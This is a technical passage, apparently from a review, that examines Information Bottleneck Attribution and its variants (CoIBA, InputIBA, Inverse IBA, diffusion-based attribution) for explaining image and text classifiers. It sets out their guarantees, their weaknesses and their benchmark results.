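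The example is close to the worst case, since real filters have both positive and negative weights and few signals align as well as these do. But it shows that a small score does not imply a small effect, and Schulz and colleagues give no threshold below which the guarantee approximately holds. A direct check is to set λ to exactly zero throughout the faint area, run the network again with fresh noise, and see whether the target keeps its probability.

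### A blank patch in the picture is not a blank patch in the layer

The guarantee applies to positions in a hidden layer, while readers of a heat map usually think about parts of a photograph. Because the receptive fields at conv4_1 in VGG-16 are 60 pixels wide and overlap, each pixel feeds into seven or eight positions along each axis, or more than 50 in total. If the position centred over a pixel scores zero, information from that pixel can still reach the later layers through neighbouring positions.

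A pixel can be ruled out only if every position that receives input from it scores zero, so the blank area has to extend about 30 pixels from it on all sides. The guarantee therefore covers no pixel in a blank strip narrower than 60 pixels, which is more than a quarter of the image's width. In the photograph with the monkeys, the claim that the tree is unnecessary is thus safer for the parts of the tree well away from the animals than for the branch next to a face.

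Enlarging the grid to image size hides this problem, because interpolation produces smooth borders at a scale of a few pixels.

### Noise that no photograph would produce

Because the noise is independent, it lacks the correlations between real activations, which strongly affects the next layer. For example, suppose a filter adds up 100 activations, each with a standard deviation of 1. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5 across real photographs, the filter's output has a standard deviation of about 71. With independent noise, the standard deviation is only 10, because most of the noise cancels.

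In a noisy area, the outputs of such a filter are therefore much closer to the average than they would be for most photographs. A zero score on the background shows that the network can make its prediction without the background when something bland replaces it. If a cat were there instead, the prediction might change.

The mismatch can also produce scores that are too high. Independent noise creates combinations of activations that do not occur in photographs, and other filters may react to them strongly. If the noise in some area pushes the network towards a wrong class, the optimiser can lower the cross-entropy by keeping the original activations there. The area then gets a positive score although it contains no evidence for the target. Elflein also points out that regions with positive scores may not contribute to the output at all, but attributes this to the overestimate.

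### What the network can do without and what it used

The network may have used a region that scores near zero, even though the region wasn't necessary for the prediction. Overlooking this is the most common mistake in reading the scores. In the photograph with two dogs, the optimiser may cover the dog on the left with noise, and the guarantee then holds for that dog because the one on the right is enough. But without the added noise, the network received both dogs, and both may have raised the probability of "dog". If someone painted over the dog on the right, the network would probably still answer "dog" because of the dog on the left, which the heat map had scored at zero.

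The same holds for redundant parts of one object. If a face and a striped tail are each enough to identify an animal, keeping one takes fewer bits than keeping both. The tail can therefore score low even if the network relies on tails whenever the face is hidden.

Elflein's post takes the stronger reading. Elflein writes that features with zero estimated information have no influence on the prediction "for sure", which contradicts the caveat in the paper. The network's ordinary prediction uses the whole feature map without noise, and the optimisation does not test which parts of the map influenced that prediction.

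The difference has practical consequences in medicine. Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021), in *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, applied IBA to a network that classified slices of lung scans as healthy or showing Covid-19. They repeat the guarantee that the masked regions are unnecessary for the prediction, and call it crucial for robust explanations. Four physicians compared IBA's maps for 30 scans with those from Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient-based method, and preferred IBA's in most cases.

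However, Demir and colleagues also wanted to use the maps to estimate how severe the disease was. Their dataset grades severity by the share of the lung that is affected. For example, up to 25% counts as mild and 25 to 50% as moderate. The classifier had learned only to separate healthy from unhealthy scans, and one clear lesion may be enough to do that. IBA can then cover the other lesions with noise without losing the prediction, so an estimate based on the remaining area would understate the severity. Demir and colleagues report that IBA tends to underestimate the relevant region. They attribute this to the way it minimises information, and suggest setting up similar equations to identify the background.

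## How much does the map depend on the layer, the settings and chance?

The trade-off weight β controls how much of the feature map the optimiser covers with noise, so changing it can make the relevant region look larger or smaller. Schulz and colleagues fitted masks for ResNet-50 at five values of β to measure this effect. At three of those values, they also ran the degradation test (here with 8 × 8 tiles) and measured localisation.

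| β | Information per activation (nats) | Correct top predictions | Degradation score | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no bottleneck | – | 76.0% | – | – |
| 0.01/k | 3.174 | 100% | – | – |
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3% | – | – |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% | 0.573 | 0.606 |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% | 0.572 | 0.620 |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% | 0.534 | 0.574 |

At the weakest penalty, the optimiser opened the mask further than its starting position, where the average was 2.500 nats. An extra nat per activation adds only 0.01 to the loss there, so removing the remaining noise lowers the loss if it improves the prediction even slightly. The dip to 96.3% at 0.1/k has no obvious cause, which is a reason not to give much weight to differences of a few points.

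As β rises from 1/k to 10/k, the information falls by 60% while the two test scores hardly change. The ranking of the regions is therefore fairly stable in this range, but the number of bits depends on β, so a figure such as "3 bits per pixel" means little unless β is also given.

At 100/k the network gets most of the images wrong, yet localisation is still 0.574, well above the 0.465 that Grad-CAM reached on the same network. A map can outline the object nicely even though the mask has destroyed the prediction. From 1000/k upwards, the map is uniform and the probability of the correct class drops to zero. (Zhu and colleagues' later version for image–text models does away with both β and the random noise.)

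### Why the masked network beats the original

At β = 10/k, the mask reduces ResNet-50's error rate from 24.0% to 1.6%, so the optimiser must have changed a wrong answer to the right one for at least 22.4% of the images.

Hiding competing evidence can have a large effect, as the earlier example of a dog beside a cat shows. Suppose the network's last layer gives "dog" a score of 4, "cat" a score of 5 and everything else a negligible score. Converted to probabilities in the usual way, these scores give "dog" 27%, and the network predicts "cat". If noise over the cat lowers the "cat" score to 0, the probability of "dog" rises to 98%, although its score is still 4. The map then describes a modified computation that lacks the competing evidence.

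Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) counted these reversals separately in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*. They used CoIBA, their own extension of IBA, on two image transformers that are right about 82% of the time. Under the mask, ViT-B correctly classified 98.8% of the images it had originally got right and 88.8% of those it had got wrong. For DeiT-B, the figures were 99.8% and 94.5%.

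If the target is the true label but the network predicted another class, the map shows which parts of the image could have supported the right answer. To explain the error, the user has to set the target to the predicted class instead. A high target probability under the noise is also weak evidence about the ordinary prediction, since the reversals show that the optimiser can usually achieve it even for a class the network did not predict.

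The same caution applies to correct predictions. If the network assigned 55% to "dog" and 45% to "cat", the mask can remove that uncertainty, and the map for "dog" may look just like the map of a confident prediction.

### Early layers and late layers

In ResNet-50, the feature map shrinks from 56 × 56 positions after conv2_3 to 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and finally 7 × 7. At the last stage, the heat map has 49 values, each covering 32 × 32 pixels, and interpolation fills in the values between them. Schulz and colleagues warn that later layers give blurrier maps for this reason.

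Early layers have finer grids, but the method overestimates the information more there than in later layers. Zhang and colleagues show this with a photograph of a broom, using layers of VGG-16 from conv4_1 back to conv1_1. The maps also assign information to a rubbish bin and other irrelevant areas. Towards conv1_1, the information spreads out evenly and the broom, the most relevant object, fades. They attribute this to the overestimate, which raises the penalty for keeping every feature, so the optimiser covers more features with noise, including the useful ones.

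The layer also affects the value of β when it is set to 10/k, because the number of activations k halves at each stage of ResNet-50, from 802,816 after conv2_3 to 100,352 after conv5_3. The penalty per nat of information is therefore eight times as large at conv5_3 as at conv2_3. Two maps made at different stages with β = 10/k differ in the penalty as well as in the layer.

Schulz and colleagues recommend layers in the middle of both networks. They show maps from several depths, but the ranges they list for their grid search include no alternative layers. Zhang and colleagues get around the trade-off by using a deep layer's mask to find a mask for the pixels.

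### Two runs on the same image

Even with the layer and β fixed, two runs can give different maps. Each step uses only ten random draws of noise, and Adam takes large steps even where the gradient is tiny. Where the benefit of keeping an activation roughly equals the penalty for keeping it, the noise can decide the direction of a step. With only ten steps, an early mistake is hard to correct. The blur reduces this variation.

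Schulz and colleagues write that maps may vary slightly for this reason even when the image contains a single object. They give no figure for the variation.

Redundant evidence can make the differences much larger. In the photograph with two dogs, small differences in the noise can determine which dog the optimiser covers, so one run may show that the left dog is unnecessary and the next that the right one is. Both results can be correct, but they don't imply that the network could do without both dogs together.

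Repeating the optimisation with different random seeds takes little compute and can reveal such cases. Averaging the resulting maps would show both dogs at about half strength. A position that scores zero in the average must have scored zero in every run, so the guarantee still applies to it. The positive scores are harder to interpret, because the network never ran with a mask that corresponds to the averaged map.

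### Layers that disagree about the same prediction

In a convolutional network, maps from different layers differ partly because the grid shrinks in later layers. The vision transformer ViT-B cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 squares and turns each into a token. The number of tokens stays the same through all 12 layers, so a map from a late layer is no coarser than one from an early layer.

Maps from different layers still disagree. When Hong and colleagues applied IBA to a photograph of a cannon, the map from layer 2 highlighted the barrel, while the maps from layers 5 and 8 highlighted the top and bottom of the wheels. In a picture of someone holding a racket, maps from early layers highlighted the person, and maps from deeper layers increasingly highlighted the racket. They found, using a standard measure of image similarity, that two maps differ more the further apart their layers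 are.

They then recorded which layer gave the best insertion or deletion score for each image. None of the 11 layers was best for more than about a fifth of the images, compared with 9% if the split were even. So no single layer is a safe recommendation for most images. But this doesn't prove that each image has its own best layer, because random variation between runs could also produce such a split if several layers have close scores. Repeated runs at one layer would show how much of the split is chance.

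One remedy is to run IBA at every layer and combine the maps. This improved the insertion and deletion scores, but only on images that the network classified with high confidence. Combining maps also requires a separate optimisation for each layer.

### One mask for several layers

CoIBA, short for comprehensive information bottleneck, adds noise at several layers in the same run and uses the same mask for all of them:

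Z_l = λR′_l + (1 − λ)ε_l.

R′_l is the activation that layer l produces after the earlier layers have received noise. The noise ε_l has the mean and variance of that layer's normal activations. The mask λ has one number per token, which applies to every channel in every layer. In ViT-B this reduces the mask from 150,528 numbers for a single layer to 196 for all the layers. Channels have to share a number because the same channel can represent different features in different layers, so a mask value fitted to channel 7 of one layer would be meaningless for channel 7 of the next.

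Hong and colleagues start from an objective that penalises information at each of the L layers:

max I[Z_L;Y] − (1/L) Σ β_l I[Z_(l−1);Z_l], where Z_0 = R_1.

This would require a separate β for every layer. To avoid the search, they penalise only the information that passes the first bottleneck:

max I[Z_L;Y] − β I[R_1;Z_1].

They justify the step by arguing that I[R_1;Z_1] is at least as large as the average of I[Z_(l−1);Z_l] over the layers, because the forward pass adds no information and each further addition of noise removes some.

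That is true of information about the original activations R_1, as long as it can travel only through Z_1. But I[Z_(l−1);Z_l] measures everything two neighbouring layers share, including random noise from earlier layers. It also grows if the network copies a value. Suppose only one number in the first layer varies, and it is normally distributed. With λ = 0.5, the first bottleneck passes 0.35 nats. If attention copies the noisy result to 100 tokens and each copy gets its own noise, the two layers share 1.97 nats. The two figures average 1.16 nats, more than three times the supposed upper bound. So the inequality doesn't hold in general, though the simplified objective may still work well.

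The score also depends on where the noise enters, and CoIBA scored best with noise at the normalisation step just before self-attention, the operation that passes information between tokens. In a standard vision transformer, a skip connection carries each token past this step unchanged. Noise in one layer therefore hides a token only from that layer's attention, and the next layer can use the token again unless it is covered by noise there too. This is probably one reason why adding layers helps.

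Hong and colleagues conclude that the discarded activations are unnecessary in every targeted layer. If λ is zero for a token and the prediction stays the same, this follows without the bound, because noise has replaced the token's activations. The conclusion is stronger than IBA's guarantee, which covers a single layer. But in ViT-B the noise starts at layer 4, and by then other tokens may have picked up information from the same square of the image. The guarantee covers the token only from layer 4 on, so the square may still have mattered to the prediction.

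### How CoIBA performs

Hong and colleagues compared the methods on 6,000 ImageNet photographs using insertion, deletion and ROAD (remove and debias). ROAD removes 20 to 80% of the pixels and fills the gaps so that the shape of the removed area reveals less about the class. Each cell below gives IBA's score, then CoIBA's.

| Test | ViT-B | DeiT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 17.23 / 13.01 | 13.95 / 11.79 | 20.88 / 15.40 |
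| Insertion (higher is better) | 59.06 / 62.58 | 50.18 / 53.96 | 54.85 / 61.14 |
| ROAD, most relevant pixels first (lower is better) | 20.99 / 16.63 | 15.62 / 11.59 | 30.55 / 22.03 |
| ROAD, least relevant pixels first (higher is better) | 68.80 / 73.68 | 61.53 / 67.12 | 66.97 / 74.88 |

In these comparisons, CoIBA also beat the five other methods, most of which were designed for transformers. It takes only about 3% longer to produce an explanation than IBA at one layer.

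FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird images, allows a more direct test because it includes ground truth about the birds' parts. CoIBA's overall score was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for IBA and 0.88 for the next best methods. Almost all of its lead over IBA came from target sensitivity, which tests whether the map highlights the right parts when one bird has parts typical of different classes. CoIBA scored 98.2 on this test and IBA scored 71.7. IBA was ahead on all four tests of completeness, for example by 97.8 to 94.2 on the preservation check.

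The jump in target sensitivity may come more from how CoIBA treats channels than from the layers it uses. IBA can suppress only the channels in a token that favour another class and keep the rest, so maps for different targets can highlight the same places. CoIBA uses one number per token, so it has to keep or suppress the token as a whole. In a separate experiment, Hong and colleagues also gave ordinary IBA one number per token, and its ROAD scores improved on images that the network had classified with low confidence.

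The comparison with IBA also favours CoIBA somewhat. IBA ran at layer 6 for every image, although the best layer varies. CoIBA needs a range of layers instead of a single one, and Hong and colleagues chose that range for its results on the insertion and deletion tests. They used layers 4 to 12 for the base-sized networks and 8 to 24 for the large ones. On ViT-B images with a confidence above 80%, extending the range from layers 4 to 6 to layers 4 to 8 raised the insertion score from 62.34 to 74.24, and extending it to layer 12 added only another 1.4 points. The extension from layer 8 to layer 12 mattered more on images with a confidence below 20%, where it raised the score from 11.94 to 24.40.

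CoIBA is also sensitive to β. ViT-B keeps nearly all its correct predictions at β = 1, the value in the main text, but 15.2% of them at β = 10. One table of settings lists β = 10, presumably by mistake, since the paper describes values above 1 as excessive.

The results for localisation are mixed. Hong and colleagues used a score that compares the heat inside the object's bounding box with the size of the highlighted area, at many thresholds. On the standard ViT-B, IBA scored 0.297 and CoIBA 0.248, but on DeiT-B CoIBA did better, with 0.269 to IBA's 0.235. Sensitivity-n barely separates the methods, because the correlations on ViT-B are about 0.04 at most. Schulz and colleagues had the same problem when they masked single pixels, so they switched to 8 by 8 tiles.

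### Does sharing the mask resolve the disagreement?

A shared mask is closer to a union of the separate masks than to their average. The optimiser covers a token only if none of the targeted layers needs it much. If layer 5 needs a token and layer 8 doesn't, the token has to stay open in both, because covering it at layer 5 would damage the prediction. This fits Hong and colleagues' observation that including deeper layers restores information that an early bottleneck alone would have removed. CoIBA also scored better than the combination of separate IBA maps, perhaps partly because the network runs with CoIBA's mask during the optimisation, whereas the combined map is tested only once it is finished.

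But using a single mask doesn't explain why the layers' maps disagree. Hong and colleagues compared CoIBA's map with single-layer maps on another transformer, Swin-B. The similarity was about 0.5 or lower, on a measure that equals 1 for identical maps. Hong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that CoIBA's map reflects every layer fairly, though a compromise that matches no layer closely would give similar values.

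Other researchers trust some layers less than others. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) skip the first few layers of a vision transformer because they regard those layers as noisy. *FocusViT* combines attention maps from different layers according to how faithful each layer is in a validation step. Both approaches assume that a layer with an unusual map is a poor source of evidence, which is not necessarily true.

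In the cannon example, the network may have relied on the barrel in early layers and on the wheels later. Or the wheel tokens may have absorbed information about the barrel by layer 5, so that the maps show the same evidence in different places. CoIBA's map cannot distinguish these cases, because it has only one number per token for all the layers. Tracing how the evidence moves through the network still requires the separate maps, with enough repeated runs to rule out chance.

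## Can the information be measured at the input instead of in a hidden layer?

Adding the noise to the pixels would remove two weaknesses of IBA's maps. The maps would no longer need enlarging to the size of the image, and each score would belong to one pixel instead of a patch up to 60 pixels wide. The mixing formula also works for pixels, but IBA's way of measuring information does not.

### Why the noise cannot simply move to the pixels

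IBA's reference is independent, normally distributed noise. Schulz and colleagues chose the normal distribution to suit the outputs of convolutional layers. Pixel values, by contrast, have a fixed minimum and maximum, and neighbouring pixels are often almost identical.

The biggest problem is that neighbouring pixels are similar. In the earlier example of 100 activations that always share one value, the true information was 2.3 nats but the scores added up to 44. A hundred pixels of clear sky or painted wood are close to that case, so the optimiser's penalty counts the same information many times. Zhang and colleagues say this overestimate made the broom fade from their maps of early layers. Lowering β would not solve the problem, because it would reduce the penalty for keeping the background as well as the broom.

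Zhang and colleagues' method, InputIBA, instead identifies what matters using a deep layer, where the normal distribution fits better. It then searches for the pixels responsible.

### How InputIBA finds a mask for the pixels

InputIBA begins with an ordinary IBA run. For VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues insert the bottleneck at conv4_1 and take ten steps with β = 10. This gives a hidden mask λ\* and a noisy feature map, Z\* = λ\*R + (1 − λ\*)ε, which differs with each draw of the noise.

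Next, the method looks for a noisy image that would produce such feature maps if VGG-16 processed it. The noisy image is

Z_G = λ_G I + (1 − λ_G)ε_G,

where I is the original image and λ_G is a mask on its pixels, called the prior mask below. The optimiser adjusts this mask together with the mean and standard deviation of the noise ε_G. If f stands for the layers up to conv4_1, the aim is for f(Z_G) to have the same distribution as Z\*.

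Zhang and colleagues use adversarial training to bring the two distributions together. A second network, the discriminator, receives feature maps from both sources and learns to tell them apart. It has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The generator is the formula for Z_G, and training adjusts its parameters to make the discriminator's task harder. Training uses slightly varied copies of the image and 200 samples of Z\*. It lasts 20 epochs, with one update of the discriminator for every five of the generator.

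Noise on the pixels cannot reproduce every combination that the hidden noise produces, because the hidden noise varies independently in 401,408 activations and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has only 150,528 values. A KL divergence can be infinite in such cases. Zhang and colleagues instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become the other and stays finite. The prior mask is the best approximation that training finds.

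The last stage optimises the final mask, Λ, on the pixels for 60 steps. The loss is again the cross-entropy for the target class plus β times an information penalty, now with β = 20. The penalty is lower for pixels that the prior mask from the adversarial training lets through.

InputIBA takes 24 seconds to make one map for a 224 by 224 image with VGG-16 on an RTX 3090 graphics card, so a thousand images take almost seven hours. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra optimisation makes InputIBA slower than IBA, and that its complexity may put people off using it. The user also has more settings to choose, because the final map depends on the hidden layer, two values of β and the length of three optimisations.

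InputIBA also inherits some of IBA's behaviour. Suppose the photograph shows two dogs and the hidden mask covers one of them with noise. The generator must then reproduce feature maps with noise in that place, so the prior mask will tend to cover the same dog.

### What the prior mask does to the penalty

For each number in the image, the penalty is the KL divergence between two normal distributions. Let μ and σ be the usual mean and standard deviation of the input. With the final mask in place, the noisy pixel has mean ΛI + (1 − Λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − Λ)σ. The reference distribution has the same form, but with the product λ_GΛ in the place of Λ. Putting both into the general formula for two normal distributions, and writing r = (I − μ)/σ as before, gives what Zhang and colleagues call Proposition 3:

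penalty = ln[(1 − λ_GΛ)/(1 − Λ)] + [(1 − Λ)² + r²(Λ − λ_GΛ)²] / [2(1 − λ_GΛ)²] − 1/2 nats.

If the prior mask is 0, the product disappears and the formula becomes IBA's score. If the prior mask is 1, the two distributions are identical, so the penalty is zero for any Λ.

A pixel with λ_G = 0.9, Λ = 0.9 and r = 1 falls between these extremes. The product λ_GΛ is 0.81, so the logarithm is ln(0.19/0.10) = 0.64. The fraction is (0.01 + 0.0081)/0.0722 = 0.25, and the penalty is 0.64 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.39 nats. Without a prior, the penalty for the same pixel would be 2.21 nats.

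| Prior mask λ_G | Penalty at Λ = 0.9 and r = 1 (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 |

The last stage can therefore keep the pixels of the broom with little penalty, while keeping most of the background is penalised almost as much as in plain IBA. As a result, the last stage does little to correct the prior mask. If the adversarial training wrongly leaves part of the background fully open, the penalty does not push the optimiser to close it. That happens only if closing it improves the prediction and so lowers the cross-entropy.

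The derivation takes two shortcuts. The final mask is applied on top of Z_G, so the reference contains noise from two sources, ε_G and the noise added by Λ. The formula is correct only if both are the same random draw. With independent draws, the penalty in the example would be 0.30 nats instead of 0.39. The formula also uses the input's usual μ and σ, although the generator learned its own mean and standard deviation for ε_G. These shortcuts change the size of the penalty, but it is still small for pixels that the prior mask leaves open.

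### What happens to the bits

In IBA, the reference distribution is the same for every image, and the proof that the average score is an upper bound on the mutual information relies on this. In InputIBA, the reference depends on the image being explained, because its mean includes λ_GΛI. The proof no longer applies, so the penalty can be far below the information that gets through. For example, if λ_G = 1 everywhere, the final mask could let the whole image through almost unchanged with a penalty of zero.

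A zero penalty doesn't show that a pixel is unnecessary, and the penalties don't add up to an amount of information in bits. Zhang and colleagues' map shows the final mask Λ instead of the penalties. The mask's values lie between 0 and 1 and have no unit. Unlike IBA's score, the mask gives no extra weight to unusual values.

The mask still supports a version of IBA's guarantee. Where Λ is zero, the network receives only noise, so if the target keeps its probability, the network can make the prediction without the original values of those pixels. This holds for each pixel separately, without the 30-pixel blank margin required at conv4_1 in VGG-16. A reader still has to check the prediction with the noise added, and small values of Λ raise the same difficulty as small scores in IBA.

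The noise that replaces the original values is also less natural at the input than in a hidden layer. Independent pixel noise looks like television static, which rarely occurs in photographs. The guarantee applies only when static fills the closed areas.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the mask with the lowest cross-entropy maximises I[Y;Z] itself, not just a lower bound on it. They consider slight variations of one image and assume that all of them have the same label. But the label is then certain even without Z, so I[Y;Z] is zero for every mask. The result is true under that assumption but gives no reason to prefer one mask to another.

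### A film review

InputIBA does not need the hidden layer to keep the layout of the input, so it can also explain networks that process text. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer LSTM on 50,000 IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes text word by word and keeps a running summary. They inserted the hidden bottleneck after the last layer and optimised the final mask on the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input words.

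Their example is a review that praises a film's cameos, script and songs. Plain IBA gave high scores to almost every word. InputIBA marked relevant words, as did two established methods, LIME and Integrated Gradients. Zhang and colleagues attribute IBA's failure to the way recurrent networks process text. The hidden layer has one position for each word, but the activations there also depend on earlier words. A high score at the position of "songs" may therefore reflect the influence of "solid script" several words earlier.

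Another possible reason IBA marked every word is that the optimiser had hardly begun to close the mask. Zhang and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.00005 for the hidden bottleneck in this experiment, compared with 1 for images. If that isn't a misprint, and if the mask started almost fully open as it does for images, Adam would need about 100,000 steps to close it halfway. A fair comparison would report how much noise the hidden mask had added by the end.

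### Noise that preserves a hidden layer

A year before IBA, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, were already optimising noise on word embeddings. Their noise has to leave a chosen hidden state almost unchanged, instead of the probability of a class. For each word i they learn one noise level σ_i, and they add the noise without weakening the signal. If s is the original hidden state, s̃ the state with noise, K the length of an embedding and c a trade-off weight, the loss is

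L = −Σ ln σ_i + E‖s̃ − s‖² / (K c σ_S²).

The first term rewards noise, and the second penalises the change in the hidden state, relative to its normal variance σ_S². In the sentence "It is very funny!", a network that classifies sentiment can tolerate a lot of noise on "It" but little on "funny".

For example, suppose each embedding is a single number and the hidden state is 2x₁ + x₂. The mean squared change in the state due to the noise is then 4σ₁² + σ₂². The loss is lowest when σ₂ is twice σ₁, where the noise on each word disturbs the state equally. The first word has double the weight and gets half the noise, so the entropy of its noise is 1 bit lower.

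Guan and colleagues tested the method on an LSTM trained to reverse sequences of four letters, a task for which they knew roughly which inputs the network should need at each step. Just before the network wrote "a", its last hidden layer mainly encoded the letters a, b and c from the input and the letters c and b that it had just written. Gradient maps showed the same reversal less clearly, and maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, another widely used method, showed no clear pattern.

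They also compared layers and networks on film reviews. In one sentence, BERT, a transformer pre-trained on large amounts of text, first discarded words such as "to" and "it" and kept "charm" and "memorable" until the end. An LSTM concentrated on the first half of the sentence and lost "memorable". BERT classified 93% of the reviews correctly and the LSTM 85%. In another test, a transformer trained with a strong penalty on large weights retained only the word "rare" in its last hidden layer. With a weaker penalty, it also retained "charm".

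These maps show what a layer retains, which is not the same as what a prediction needs. The noise has to preserve evidence both for and against the predicted class. If the prediction is "dog", for example, the optimiser cannot raise the network's confidence by hiding a cat in the same image. It also cannot hide one of two dogs if the hidden state registers both. But a layer can retain details that the rest of the network ignores, and these also get a high score. Guan and colleagues distinguish their measure from a word's contribution to the output.

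Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, apply the same idea to images, with one noise level per pixel. To compare layers fairly, they adjust the trade-off until the noise disturbs each layer by a fixed multiple of the disturbance from a small standard noise. They also measure how well a decoder network can rebuild each pixel from the hidden layer. A layer may discard a pixel in the middle of a blue wall, but the decoder can still recover its colour from the pixels around it. Adding noise to individual pixels cannot reveal this, because it makes neighbouring pixels differ in ways they would not on a real wall.

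Some of the same researchers later used measures of this kind to study whole networks. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022) uses the pixel entropies to examine how a small network learns from a larger one. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a visual tool for text classifiers built around a measure based on mutual information.

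### Finer maps of chest X-rays from hidden layers

In *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) look for sharper maps. Despite the title, they add noise to hidden layers of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and not to the input. They run IBA at three depths, threshold each map to black and white, and keep only the areas that all three mark. The early layers contribute finer outlines, and the late layer excludes irrelevant areas that the early maps include.

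To test localisation, Khakzar and colleagues compared the maps with boxes that experts had drawn around signs of disease. They divided the area shared by the map and the box by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The combined map scored 0.189 on average, compared with 0.114 for IBA at one layer and 0.077 for Grad-CAM. All three scores are low, partly because many of the signs are small.

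The combination weakens the guarantee, though. An area drops out of the map if any of the three layers gives it a low score, and different layers can drop different areas. The network never runs with all the dropped areas hidden together, so hiding them all might change the prediction.

The same paper addresses a problem that matters more in medicine, which is that IBA can ignore a second lesion once the first is enough for the diagnosis. Khakzar and colleagues reverse the roles of signal and noise:

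Z_inv = λε + (1 − λ)R.

A mask value of 1 now removes an activation. The optimiser searches for the smallest removal that destroys the evidence for the target, so it has to find every lesion that could support the diagnosis. In an X-ray of an enlarged heart, this method, Inverse IBA, marked both sides of the heart. In an X-ray from BrixIA, a Covid-19 dataset that grades six regions of the lungs from 0 to 3, ordinary IBA marked only two of the regions with the top grade, and Inverse IBA marked all of them. Inverse IBA also marked one region with a grade of 1, so it can include areas that provide little evidence.

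Inverse IBA had higher overlap scores than IBA for all three severity detectors on BrixIA, for example 0.245 versus 0.130 for grade 2. But it scored lower on the general chest X-rays, with 0.088 versus 0.114 for IBA.

### Noise from diffusion models

Zhang and colleagues' prior mask is a way around the badly fitting normal distribution. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, try to do without that distribution. They add noise directly to the pixels and borrow their method of measuring information from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The noisy image is

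z = √sigmoid(α) · x + √sigmoid(−α) · ε,

with a separate α for every number in the image. The squares of the two weights always add up to 1. If a pixel has a variance of 1 across the dataset, it therefore keeps that variance at every noise level, whereas IBA's mixture loses half of it at λ = 0.5. Each α is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio γ, so α = 0 means equal amounts of signal and noise.

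A U-Net, a network that turns one image into another of the same size, predicts the values of α. Chen and colleagues train it for each image on the cross-entropy for the target class plus β times the average α. They then calculate the map separately, using a known result from information theory. As the signal gets stronger, the mutual information grows at half the rate of the smallest average error with which anyone could reconstruct the original from the noisy version:

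dI/dγ = ½ mmse(γ).

Adding up this error from pure noise to the chosen γ and halving the total gives the information. For a normally distributed pixel with variance 1, the error is 1/(1 + γ), so the information is ½ ln(1 + γ). At γ = 1 this is 0.35 nats, which matches the true value for a half-open mask in the earlier example. Nobody knows the smallest possible error for real photographs, so a second U-Net learns to remove noise, and its error serves as the estimate. This method doesn't assume that pixels are normally distributed.

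The published procedure departs from the theory in two ways. First, it trains the noise-removing network on a single image, but a valid estimate needs a network trained on many. A network that has memorised the image can reconstruct it from any amount of noise, so the error and the information would both shrink towards zero as training continues. Second, the printed formula starts adding at α = 0, where signal and noise are equal, although pure noise corresponds to α = −∞. Taken literally, it gives a negative score to every pixel with more noise than signal.

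Mutual information falls with the signal-to-noise ratio but not in proportion to it, although Chen and colleagues argue that lowering one is equivalent to lowering the other. For the normally distributed pixel, lowering α from 5 to 0 removes 2.2 nats of mutual information, while lowering it from −5 to −10 removes about 0.003. Both changes reduce the average α, and so the penalty, by the same amount. The U-Net can therefore lower its loss as much by adding noise to a pixel that is already unreadable as by hiding a readable one. Guan and colleagues' term −ln σ behaves in the same way, whereas IBA's penalty levels off at zero once the noise has replaced the signal.

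| Method | Noise added to | What has to survive | What the map shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | a hidden layer | the target class | KL divergence in bits |
| InputIBA | pixels or word embeddings | the target class | the mask, from 0 to 1 |
| Noise on word embeddings (2019) | word embeddings | a hidden state | the noise level |
| Diffusion noise | pixels | the target class | an estimate of information |

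To compare the maps, Chen and colleagues start from an image of pure noise and restore the original values in order of their scores until VGG-16 reaches 90% confidence. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, their method needed 2.5% of the values on average, InputIBA 13.2% and IBA 16.5%. The test suits their method particularly well, because the U-Net learned to keep the prediction intact with noise everywhere else. A set of pixels can also be enough for the classifier to make its prediction without showing what it normally relies on, and an optimiser that can adjust 150,528 noise levels separately has many ways to find such sets.

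They then checked how many of the restored values lay within a precise outline of the object. The share was 51% for their diffusion method, 49% for IBA and 47% for InputIBA. About half of the diffusion method's values fell outside the outline, even though it had an easier task here, since it only had to place its top 2.5% inside.

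## Does the method carry over to text, transformers and image–text models?

InputIBA moved the noise to the input, while other researchers kept it in a hidden layer and applied IBA to different kinds of networks. IBA needs only a layer to add noise to and an output to preserve, so it should also work on networks that process text or have no classes.

### Scoring words in BERT

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) were the first to use IBA on a transformer, in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*. They trained BERT on several classification tasks, froze its weights and inserted the bottleneck after the ninth of its 12 layers (the tenth for one dataset). They kept Schulz and colleagues' optimiser settings and set β so that the weighted information penalty was about ten times the cross-entropy.

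Each token has 768 numbers at that layer, and its score is the sum of their KL divergences. This gives one score per token, so the scores don't need to be resized to match the input.

The tests covered four datasets. IMDB contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and AG News contains news articles to sort by topic. In MNLI and RTE, the network decides whether one sentence follows from another. MNLI has two test sets, one with the same genres as the training data and one with different genres. For each text, Jiang and colleagues removed the 11% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the target's probability fell in the original BERT, without the bottleneck.

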